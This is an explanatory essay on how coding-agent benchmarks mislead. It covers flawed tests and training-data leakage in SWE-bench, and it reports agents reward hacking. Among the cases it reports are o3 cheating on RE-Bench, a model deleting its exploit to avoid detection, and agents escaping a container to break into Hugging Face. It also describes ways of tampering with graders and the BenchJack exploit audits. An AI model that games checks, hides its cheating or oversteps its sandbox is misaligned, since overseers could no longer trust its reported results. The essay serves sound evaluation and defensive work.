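The auditors ran OpenAI's o3 reasoning model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every problem that an engineer had flagged. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the 138 problems had faults in the tests or the description serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

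In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different function name fails before the tests run.

Another 18.8% had tests that checked for work the description didn't request. For example, one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a change that fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

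OpenAI's audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it covered, or about 82 problems. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one of the main reasons a good model fails. The 82 problems mean that at least 16.4% of the full 500 are flawed. The true share could be higher, because some of the 362 problems outside the audit may also have unfair tests that o3 happened to satisfy. Even 16.4% is hard to square with Epoch AI's earlier description of the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low".

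OpenAI's audit found tests that reject correct patches, but some later accounts report the opposite. CodeSOTA, an online guide to coding benchmarks, says that OpenAI found tests that would fail to catch the bug, and so would let wrong patches through. Rejecting correct patches lowers scores, while accepting wrong ones raises them. SWE-bench also has tests that accept wrong patches, but auditing tasks that a model often fails is a poor way to find them.

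### Fifteen turns of questions

The audit's other half looked for contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could use what had worked so far to change its questions, the other model's background instructions and even the opening words of that model's answer.

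After each turn, another model judged how much new information the target had produced about the task and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

All three models could recall details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task identifier and part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query its database when a username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the exact condition in the gold patch, which also covers a missing password, something the hint had not mentioned.
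- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method involved in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library. It also quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier. It reproduced details of the description, the old and new versions of a Django rule for valid usernames, and the line numbers of the change.

The Astropy example is weaker evidence than it looks because the lines Claude recited were in the code until the human fix deleted them, so an agent would see them during a normal test. Claude's answer shows that it had learned Astropy's source code and could connect this passage with the issue, but not necessarily that it had seen the fix. The Django examples are stronger evidence because both models produced code that existed only after the fix.

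OpenAI published these examples without saying how many tasks produced strong evidence. The audit therefore shows that all three models had seen at least some of the benchmark, but not which was the most contaminated or how many points any of them gained.

### How leakage and unfair tests reinforce each other

An unfair test requires a detail that the issue omits, so a model will usually fail it unless it remembers the original fix. Passing then depends more on exposure to the answer than on programming skill. This seems to have happened with `edit_only`, one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible.

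Let *b* be the share of tasks with unstated requirements, *c* the share of fair tasks that a model solves and *m* the share of unfair tasks on which it supplies the missing detail, by memory or luck. Then

score = (1 − *b*)*c* + *bm*.

Suppose *b* is 16.4%, OpenAI's lower bound, and two models each solve 90% of the fair tasks. The first never supplies the missing details and scores 75.2%, while the second supplies them half the time and scores 83.4%. The eight-point difference looks like a clear advance, although the models are equally good at the work the tasks describe.

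The 31 almost impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, and the best published score had risen by six points in the six months before the audit. Gains of this size were therefore no longer good evidence of better programming. This does not prove that the rise came from memory, since a model can sometimes guess an obvious function name.

Leakage also makes unfair tests harder to find. Auditors usually look for them among the tasks that strong models fail. If a model has memorized the detail that an unfair test requires, it passes, and the auditors don't review that task. Some of the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit could have unfair tests that were missed this way.

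### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the public tasks were broken. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

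This time, OpenAI screened the whole public set instead of starting with one model's failures. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the full set). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%).

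There were four kinds of fault: overly strict tests, instructions that left out requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little. Tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass, so the 30% figure, unlike February's 59.4%, includes faults that raise scores as well as faults that lower them. The reviewers disagreed most about these tests. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

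Given these figures, the 80.3% pass rate looks oddly high. If every broken task were impossible except those with weak tests, an honest agent could pass at most about 75 to 77%. The excess does not prove leakage, because some broken tasks may still be solvable and agents sometimes guess correctly. But Jain found that Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with access to the web and history and 73.0% without, which suggests that retrieved answers explain part of the excess.

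Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, audited the same 731 tasks. One of them helped create SWE-Bench Pro, so the audit is independent of OpenAI but not of the benchmark's makers. Models flagged possible faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks from the final round and correcting instructions. When they changed an instruction, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the new text alone. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, counting each task under its main defect.

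| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66%, is much higher than OpenAI's 30%, mostly because it includes 223 tasks whose only specific change was to the grading files. Often this change made the grader run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests, which does not mean that the old grade was wrong. Unstated requirements, contradictions and inadequate tests, the faults closest to OpenAI's four kinds, account for 190 tasks, or 26%, so the two audits agree fairly well.

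The repairs also support the claim that missing information rather than difficulty caused many of the failures. A set of 27 tasks with corrected instructions included 18 that no agent tested on the original version had solved. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. With web access blocked, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark.

Dan and colleagues acknowledge that this score could still include memorised answers, because the public fixes are older than the models. Repairing a test and blocking the web do not remove what the model learned in training.

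### What recall can prove

When a model reproduces the text of a fix that was not in its prompt, the simplest explanation is that it saw the text in training. The evidence is strongest for long or unusual passages. A model could write a one-line fix for a clearly described bug without remembering it, because the fix may be obvious.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave models the issues from SWE-bench Verified one piece at a time, without the code or tests, while experts checked the responses for details the models hadn't yet been shown. Every model they tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. But that figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model might do from general knowledge of the project. The models recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18% of the tasks, which is better evidence that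 they had seen the answers.

Comparing results across benchmarks helps to separate memorisation from ordinary coding habits. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) removed entire functions from files and asked models to rewrite them without a specification. They measured what share of five-token sequences matched the human version. The overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks but only 18% on other benchmarks. Since programmers write many things in much the same way, a model might match roughly 18% without having memorised the task, and only the excess suggests recall.

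A model's failure to recall a benchmark answer is weak evidence that it never saw the answer. The questioner may have asked badly. In OpenAI's method, the questioner was a model that already had the answers, and it still needed up to 15 turns. The tested model may also remember enough to choose the right approach but not enough to recite the patch.

Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend adding canaries, which are random strings, to benchmark files. A model that reproduces one has almost certainly had access to the file that contained it. This works for files written for the benchmark, but the original GitHub repository has no canary, so a model could learn the fix there without leaving any trace.

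### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

An agent that has never seen a project should struggle to name the file that needs changing from the bug report alone. Liang and colleagues tested this by giving models only the bug report and the project's name. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On tasks from other repositories, including well-known projects such as NumPy and pandas, no model exceeded 53%. Liang and colleagues also calculated results without the bug reports that mentioned a file path or import, since these details could give the answer away.

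Prathifkumar and colleagues reported a larger gap for two older Claude models. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file in the fix for 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but for only 12.2% of tasks from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs in popular projects. They take the gap as a sign that the models had trained on SWE-bench Verified.

Much of that gap may come from requiring the model to name every file, which is harder when a fix touches several, and BeetleBox fixes probably touch more. When naming one correct file was enough, the model's score rose from 65% to 72.8% on Verified and from 12.2% to 43% on BeetleBox, which cuts the advantage on Verified to a factor of 1.7. Prathifkumar and colleagues also say that results on Verified were always better, but in their own tables, Claude 3.5 with access to the list of files named at least one correct file in 83.6% of Verified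 tasks and in 87.2% of a set of tasks from January 2025.

A high score on this test shows that the model has learned about the project, the issue or both. The score can't distinguish a memorised fix from the general knowledge an experienced Django developer would have. A low score is evidence against detailed familiarity, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because the model may still reproduce a memorised fix once the code is in its input.

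### Comparing old tasks with new ones

If contamination raises scores, a model should do worse on tasks that appeared after its training cutoff. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite SWE-Bench+, which collected newer issues and found much lower resolve rates. Contamination could explain this drop, but so could harder tasks or less familiar projects. If scores don't drop, contamination probably added little, provided that the older and newer tasks are equally difficult and the agent could not look up the answers to either.

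Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing each task with a disguised version. They reword the issue, rename the project's files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), rearrange definitions and rewrite some of the code. They also check that the program behaves as before and still has the bug.

The disguise lowered the scores of three models by 6.0 to 11.2 points across the full 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A fourth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its result isn't comparable. Renaming caused most of the drop. Rewording the issue made no difference to two of the models and lowered the scores of the other two.

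But names also carry useful meaning, so changing them could make a task harder even for a model with no memory of it. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% (19 tasks) with or without the disguise.

This result is encouraging but not decisive. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model's success rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, a loss of about a quarter. A proportional loss from 19 successes would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide in a sample of 110. The disguise might therefore make new tasks somewhat harder too, in which case memory would explain less of the drop on the old ones.

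### How much leakage raises a score

Leakage inflates an agent's score by the number of tasks the agent passes with the answer available and fails without it. Finding that the agent recalled a task or looked up the fix does not show how much the score was inflated, because the agent might have solved the task anyway.

Blocking access to the answers lowers scores by much less than the amount of leakage would suggest. In Jain's study, Opus 4.8 retrieved the answer in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by 14.1 points when the answers were out of reach, so it could apparently solve around three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the answer without that help. Dan and colleagues found something similar. One leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) when they blocked the site.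 It may have failed some of the other 114 by chance, since agents do not always repeat a success.

Leakage could also inflate scores by more than these drops. Blocking the web leaves the model's memory intact, and changing names does not erase what the model has learned about the logic of a fix. A model could benefit from both kinds of leakage at once, and none of these experiments measures the combined effect.

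Inflation can mislead a team choosing a model because it raises some models' scores more than others. On SWE-Bench Pro, sealing off the answers lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points and Composer 2.5's by 20.7 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test covering several programming languages, it reduced Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.4 from 12.2 points to 6.8.

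## How graders come to accept wrong code

An agent that has never seen the answer can still get a passing grade for wrong code. Sometimes the test results are accurate, but the tests never exercise the behaviour that the patch got wrong. In other cases, the agent influences the verdict, for example by changing the environment in which the tests run. A grader needs both thorough tests and protection against tampering, because each addresses only one of these problems.

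### A test that passed for the wrong reason

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traces how one weak test accepted a wrong patch. Django's command-line tools send their output through a wrapper whose `flush` method should push out any waiting text but does nothing. The task is to fix that. The official test writes text, calls `flush`, writes more text and then checks whether the underlying output received a flush at any point.

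The model Qwen3-Coder-30B left `flush` unchanged and made every write trigger a flush instead. This passed the test, although calling `flush` still did nothing. The patch also crashed on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before. Another model, Devstral Small 2, fixed the method correctly, and both patches passed the test. This is one patch for one issue, so it shows how wrong code can pass a weak test but not how often that happens.

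Weak tests get into benchmarks because the usual entry check only runs the tests before and after the human fix. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, this shows that a correct patch can pass, but not that a wrong one will fail.

### How many passing patches are wrong

In 2024, *SWE-Bench+* screened the SWE-bench successes of one agent and model pair. It attributed 32.67% of them to leaked solutions and another 31.08% to weak tests. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe a single system that newer ones have long since outperformed.

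Zhang and colleagues provide newer and better-documented evidence from SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. It works like SWE-bench, except that the hidden tests determine which behaviour is rewarded in training. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made eight attempts at each of 512 tasks that the researchers had already screened for other faults, and produced 1,854 distinct passing patches.

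Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then judged every patch without seeing the tests or the human fix. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models judged it wrong and a script proved that it had broken something, by producing the same output on the original code and the human fix but a different output on the patch. By this rule, 484 (26.1%) of the passing patches were wrong. This is an accepted-error rate, so a stronger coding model might have a lower one with the same tests.

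The 26.1% could be too low, because the rule counts only patches that break something new and misses those that fix only part of the issue. For another 37.3% of the passing patches, the two models did not agree that the patch was correct, but there was no confirmed proof that it was wrong. The figure could also be too high. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the false positives without knowing the verdicts, and one judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12. If the same proportions held for all 484, the confirmed share would fall to between 17% and 21%. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which strengthened tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, so about a fifth is plausible for both collections.

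Between 19 and 36% of passing patches were false positives, meaning wrong code that passed the tests, regardless of the model's success rate on the task. But tests that reject correct code were concentrated in tasks the model never solved.

Adding more tests caught only some of the wrong patches. The researchers turned their scripts into 493 new tests, which rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches (55%). In a later sample of passing patches, the new tests caught only about 25% of the false positives. Roughly half of the false positives in that sample came from tasks that had no new tests.

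### Security holes that tests don't look for

Functional tests usually supply the kind of input an ordinary user would, so they are unlikely to reveal what an attacker could do. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on Python tasks that asked for secure code or the repair of a known vulnerability. They checked whether each patch parsed and passed the available tests, then used automated security checks to select suspicious patches for manual review.

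In 1,030 runs, 170 patches passed the tests but were confirmed to be insecure. Of these, 48.2% left out a necessary protection, 30.6% introduced a new vulnerability and 21.2% contained a protection that was too weak. One patch was supposed to stop outsiders from inserting their own commands into a program. It limited the input length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. It passed because the tests contained only harmless input.

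The 170 cases are 16.5% of all runs. Their share of the patches that passed the tests must be at least that high, since some runs failed the tests. But every agent used GPT-4o-mini, which is now old and weak, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents. It also omits any vulnerability that the automated checks missed. The frameworks that used a language model as a reviewer did not catch these failures either, and that finding is more likely to hold for newer models.

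### Working code that falls short of the request

A patch can pass the tests and still not meet the project's needs. In August 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests, which the model could not see. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found that none could be merged without changes.

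Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One had a fault in its core function, which makes it a false positive in the strict sense. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four patches are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate, since one in four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the model is old. The review does show that a patch can pass the tests without being ready to merge, so a team should decide which of the two it means by "correct".

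In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked more capable agents, GitHub's Copilot running on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of components that other programs could reuse. A hidden suite of 222 tests checked how the table behaved. The tests needed something on screen to click on, so they ran against a demonstration program that was supposed to use the library.

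In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. In one of these runs, the agent never used the tests and passed 161. The other 11 runs ended with 221 or 222 tests passed.

In seven of those 11 runs, however, at least part of the behaviour was in the demonstration program, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. Ma and colleagues checked this by disabling the library's code. All 29 column-resizing tests still passed in one run, but 12 of them failed in another run with the same score. One GPT-5.5 agent passed 221 tests without delivering a library, although it reported that the components were finished.

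Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking. The tests were accurate and the agents did not tamper with them, but the suite could not check where the behaviour was implemented. Claude used its library properly in all three runs when the prompt described the tests as a development aid rather than the goal, but in only one of three under a looser prompt. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests. Three runs per condition are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that a score can rise by 50 tests or more even when the agent does not deliver the requested product.

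### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents often add tests to their own pull requests, and a reviewer may take the mere presence of a test file as evidence that the code works. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests on GitHub. In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained either no explicit check or only a weak one, such as confirming that a function returned something.

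That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they are. The researchers searched only the changed lines for known patterns, so they would have missed any good checks already in a modified file. Newly created files give a fairer comparison. The share of them with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so current agents may do better. Even a strong check can test for the wrong value, particularly when an agent misunderstands the task and writes both the code and the test.

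### Eight ways for an agent to influence its grade

A grader for coding tasks has to run code that the agent wrote. If that code runs alongside the tests, it may be able to affect them, and the grader can accept a report that the agent's patch has altered. Exploiting the grader to get a high score instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed known incidents and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes.

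| Flaw class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, locally or online |
| Remote code execution into the evaluator | The grader directly runs or interprets material that the agent supplied |
| LLM-judge prompt injection | Text in the agent's output can sway a language model that acts as judge |
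| Weak string matching | The grader looks for expected words, which an agent can supply without doing the task |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task itself |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a signal, such as a test report, that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it doesn't need, such as administrator rights or open internet access |

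Besides tampering, the classes include leakage, such as shipping answers with the test, and weak testing, such as gaps in the evaluation logic. Small flaws can also combine into a serious one. For instance, open internet access can distort the score only if an answer is available online.

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an auditing system that uses a coding agent to look for these flaws before anyone runs the benchmark. Its audit has three stages:

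1. **Reconnaissance.** BenchJack sets up the benchmark, maps how it scores an attempt and notes every point at which the grader handles something the agent controls.
2. **Flaw scan.** It searches for the eight classes, with the help of conventional code-analysis tools, and records the location and severity of each flaw.
3. **Exploit construction.** It builds a working exploit and refines it to get the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

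The third stage matters because suspected flaws are hard to verify, but anyone can check whether an exploit raises the score. Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90%.

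The figure of 219 is less informative than the figure of nine, because most of the flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. A benchmark with dozens of small flaws could still give roughly the right score, while a single flaw could make every score meaningless. On six of the ten benchmarks, the main problem was isolation failure, trust in untrusted output, or both.

### What repeated patching achieved

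Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair each benchmark. Nearly all the repairs stopped the original exploit. But when BenchJack ran new attacks on the repaired versions, only four repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Replaying the original exploit was a static test that overstated security, just as fixed attack sets do for prompt injection.

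Repair worked best on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks on each fell from near 100% to below 10%, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any task on WebArena or OSWorld.

The benchmarks where patching failed had a flaw in their basic design. If the agent and the grader run in the same process, closing one route between them leaves others open, and only a redesign that separates them will help.

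### How often agents cheat without being told to

BenchJack measures how much a determined auditor can exploit a benchmark, but an agent given an ordinary task may never try to exploit it. Estimating how much exploits distort real scores therefore requires separately measuring how often agents exploit their graders unprompted.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often OpenAI's o3 cheated. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. The rate exceeds 30% only on RE-Bench, although Wang and colleagues cite METR as finding reward hacking in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

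METR suggests that the gap may have arisen because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have put the idea of doing so into the model's context. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the harness was different. A model's "cheating rate", like an attack success rate, therefore depends heavily on the set-up, so a single figure for either has limited meaning.

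The rates are also likely underestimates. METR looked for suspicious runs in two ways, by flagging unusually high scores and by having a model read the transcripts. In runs by an older Claude model, the two methods together found five genuine cases, but only two of the five were found by both.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't seem to explain much of the cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its own cheating plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR described the work as helping scientists with real research, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. People working on METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

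Other wording can work better. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, recorded o3 cheating in all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but a more situational instruction reduced the count to three of ten. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs, but a language model judged which runs counted as cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes cheating much easier to recognise. Its tests contradict the task description, so any pass is evidence of cheating. Frontier models often passed, and stronger models generally passed more often than weaker ones. These results don't show how often an agent will cheat on normal work, where an honest solution can pass, but they suggest that greater capability alone won't solve the problem.

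In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated the following month and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Three scores for one model

Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, but did not publish the rate. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

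| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so this task could be well beyond the horizon, exactly at it or well within it.

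None of the three treatments shows what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions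 as a result.

A team deciding what an agent may do unattended should count cheating as failure, because a run that passed by cheating produced no usable work. The team should also report the number of such runs separately, since an agent whose failures are visible is easier to supervise than one whose failures look like successes.

An undetected cheat counts as a success in all three rows of the table, so even the 11.3 hours under the strictest rule could be too high. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted its exploit after using it, to avoid detection. METR warns that training a model against a cheating detector may teach it to cheat in ways the detector misses. The measured rate of cheating would then fall, but scores would still be inflated.

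## Keeping tests and verdicts out of the agent's reach

Checks made after a run will miss some cheating, so benchmark designers also try to prevent tampering from changing the result. They want verifier-owned tests, which the verifier holds and runs and the agent cannot read or change. But the tests, the expected answers and the program that decides the verdict may all be in the environment where the agent's code runs. Designs differ mainly in how much of this they move elsewhere.

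### Tests in the agent's own container

Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tests in the same container where the agent worked, so everything the agent changed, including system tools and background processes, is still in place when grading starts. In one known attack, the agent replaced a download tool that the test set-up later used. The set-up then installed a doctored test runner that reported success whether or not the code worked.

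METR's Task Standard also grades in the agent's container, but it runs the scoring code under a separate user account, which protects the scorer's own files. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scorer still takes its measurements from an environment the agent controls.

### A clean container for the patch

SWE-bench and DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of long software engineering tasks, apply the patch in a fresh container and run the tests there, so a doctored download tool or a background process is left behind in the old container. But any file the patch adds is carried into the new container, and the patch's code runs alongside the tests. In SWE-bench, a patch can include a file that changes the reported test results before the grader reads them. The grader's safeguard against faked passing lines works only if the test command also exits with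 an error.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how well grading in a clean container prevents cheating. They moved the grading of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into separate containers that received only the agent's output files. Claude Opus 5 then tried to pass each task without solving it, with different amounts of help. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

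| What the attacker knew | Shared container | Separate container | Separate container, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

With separation, attackers did better without the documented exploits than with them, but separation barely hindered attackers who could read the verifier. The last row applies to public benchmarks, because anyone can read their grading code. A company that keeps its verifier private may be closer to the first row, as long as the code never leaks.

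### Repairing a verifier by attacking it

The last column shows the effect of verifier hardening, an automated cycle of attack and repair. One copy of a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, reads the verifier and looks for a way to cheat. If it succeeds, another copy changes the verifier or the list of files that may enter the grading container. The cycle then repeats on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

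The first two rounds cut Opus 5's success rate with the source code from 96.1% to 76.8%, while the last five cut it only from 67.0% to 63.1%. A task from Astropy shows why repeated repair was necessary. The attacker disabled a library function that the tests used to compare results, the repairer wrote a replacement, and the attacker then overwrote it. In later attacks, the attacker made up answers or skipped tests. Opus 5 succeeded in all three attempts against a version that the repairer had fixed only once, but failed in all three after all the repairs.

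A repair to the verifier can also block honest work. Before accepting one, Zeng and colleagues had a model review the change, replayed known correct solutions and asked a fresh agent to solve the task. One repair passed all 11 replays but excluded a file that the fresh agent's correct solution needed. Without these three checks, 71.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts passed, compared with 91.2% with them. Attacks also succeeded less often without the checks (57.5% instead of 63.1%), so a team that measured only attacks would have preferred the unchecked verifier.

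### A verdict from outside

Hardening leaves the verdict in the environment where the agent's code runs. SplitBench, the system that Houlamy and colleagues built, moves it out. One of the DeepSWE tasks they converted asks the agent to extend a small programming language called ABS so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, gives "ace". SplitBench grades it as follows:

1. The agent changes the program that runs ABS code. It can try its own examples, but they don't count towards the verdict.
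2. When the agent stops, SplitBench captures the files it changed in the directories meant for its work. It leaves out test files and compiled programs. The captured files are the candidate.
3. SplitBench copies the candidate into a fresh copy of the original environment, builds the program and saves a snapshot.
4. For each case, which is one test or a group that the original benchmark runs together, it starts a new environment from the snapshot, with no network access. It sends in the inputs, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, but not the expected results.
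5. A small program called the adapter runs the candidate on each input and returns whatever comes out. It does not judge the result.
6. SplitBench checks the size and format of the returned data.
7. The Oracle, a separate program that alone holds the expected answers, compares the results and decides the verdict.

A candidate must pass every case, and a crash or timeout counts as a failure. Its code can take over the testing environment and report success, but the Oracle checks only for the right values. The code can't copy the expected answer, "ace", from the environment because it was never there.

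The table compares this with the simpler designs. Several rows correspond to the flaw classes that BenchJack looks for.

| Flaw | Agent's own container | Clean container | SplitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's leftovers affect the tests | Open | Closed, except for files in the patch | Closed |
| The patch fakes a test result | Open | Mostly open | Closed, except for many regression tests |
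| The patch reads expected answers during grading | Open | Open | Closed |
| One test case interferes with another | Open | Open | Closed |
| Harmful output attacks the grading program | Open | Open | Contained by limits on format, time and memory |
| The answers are already public | Open | Open | Open |
| The tests accept wrong code | Open | Open | Open |

Regression tests are an exception because some DeepSWE tasks have thousands of them, and converting each one would take a lot of work. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench still relies on the test runner's report of whether existing features work. A patch that adds the requested feature but breaks something else could hide the damage.

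Every design needs separate rules for network access. SplitBench lets the agent reach only approved sites, but it can't control what the agent does there. It also depends on the agent being unable to escape its container. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped a container through a flaw in the Linux kernel, and such an attack would defeat all of SplitBench's protections.

### How well SplitBench worked

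Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert existing tasks, with one agent writing each conversion and another reviewing it. They converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, at a median cost of about $10 in model use. The reviewing agents found something to correct in 173 of those 180.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then attempted the tasks, and Houlamy and colleagues gave the same finished files to SplitBench and to the benchmark's original grader. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which SplitBench ignores.

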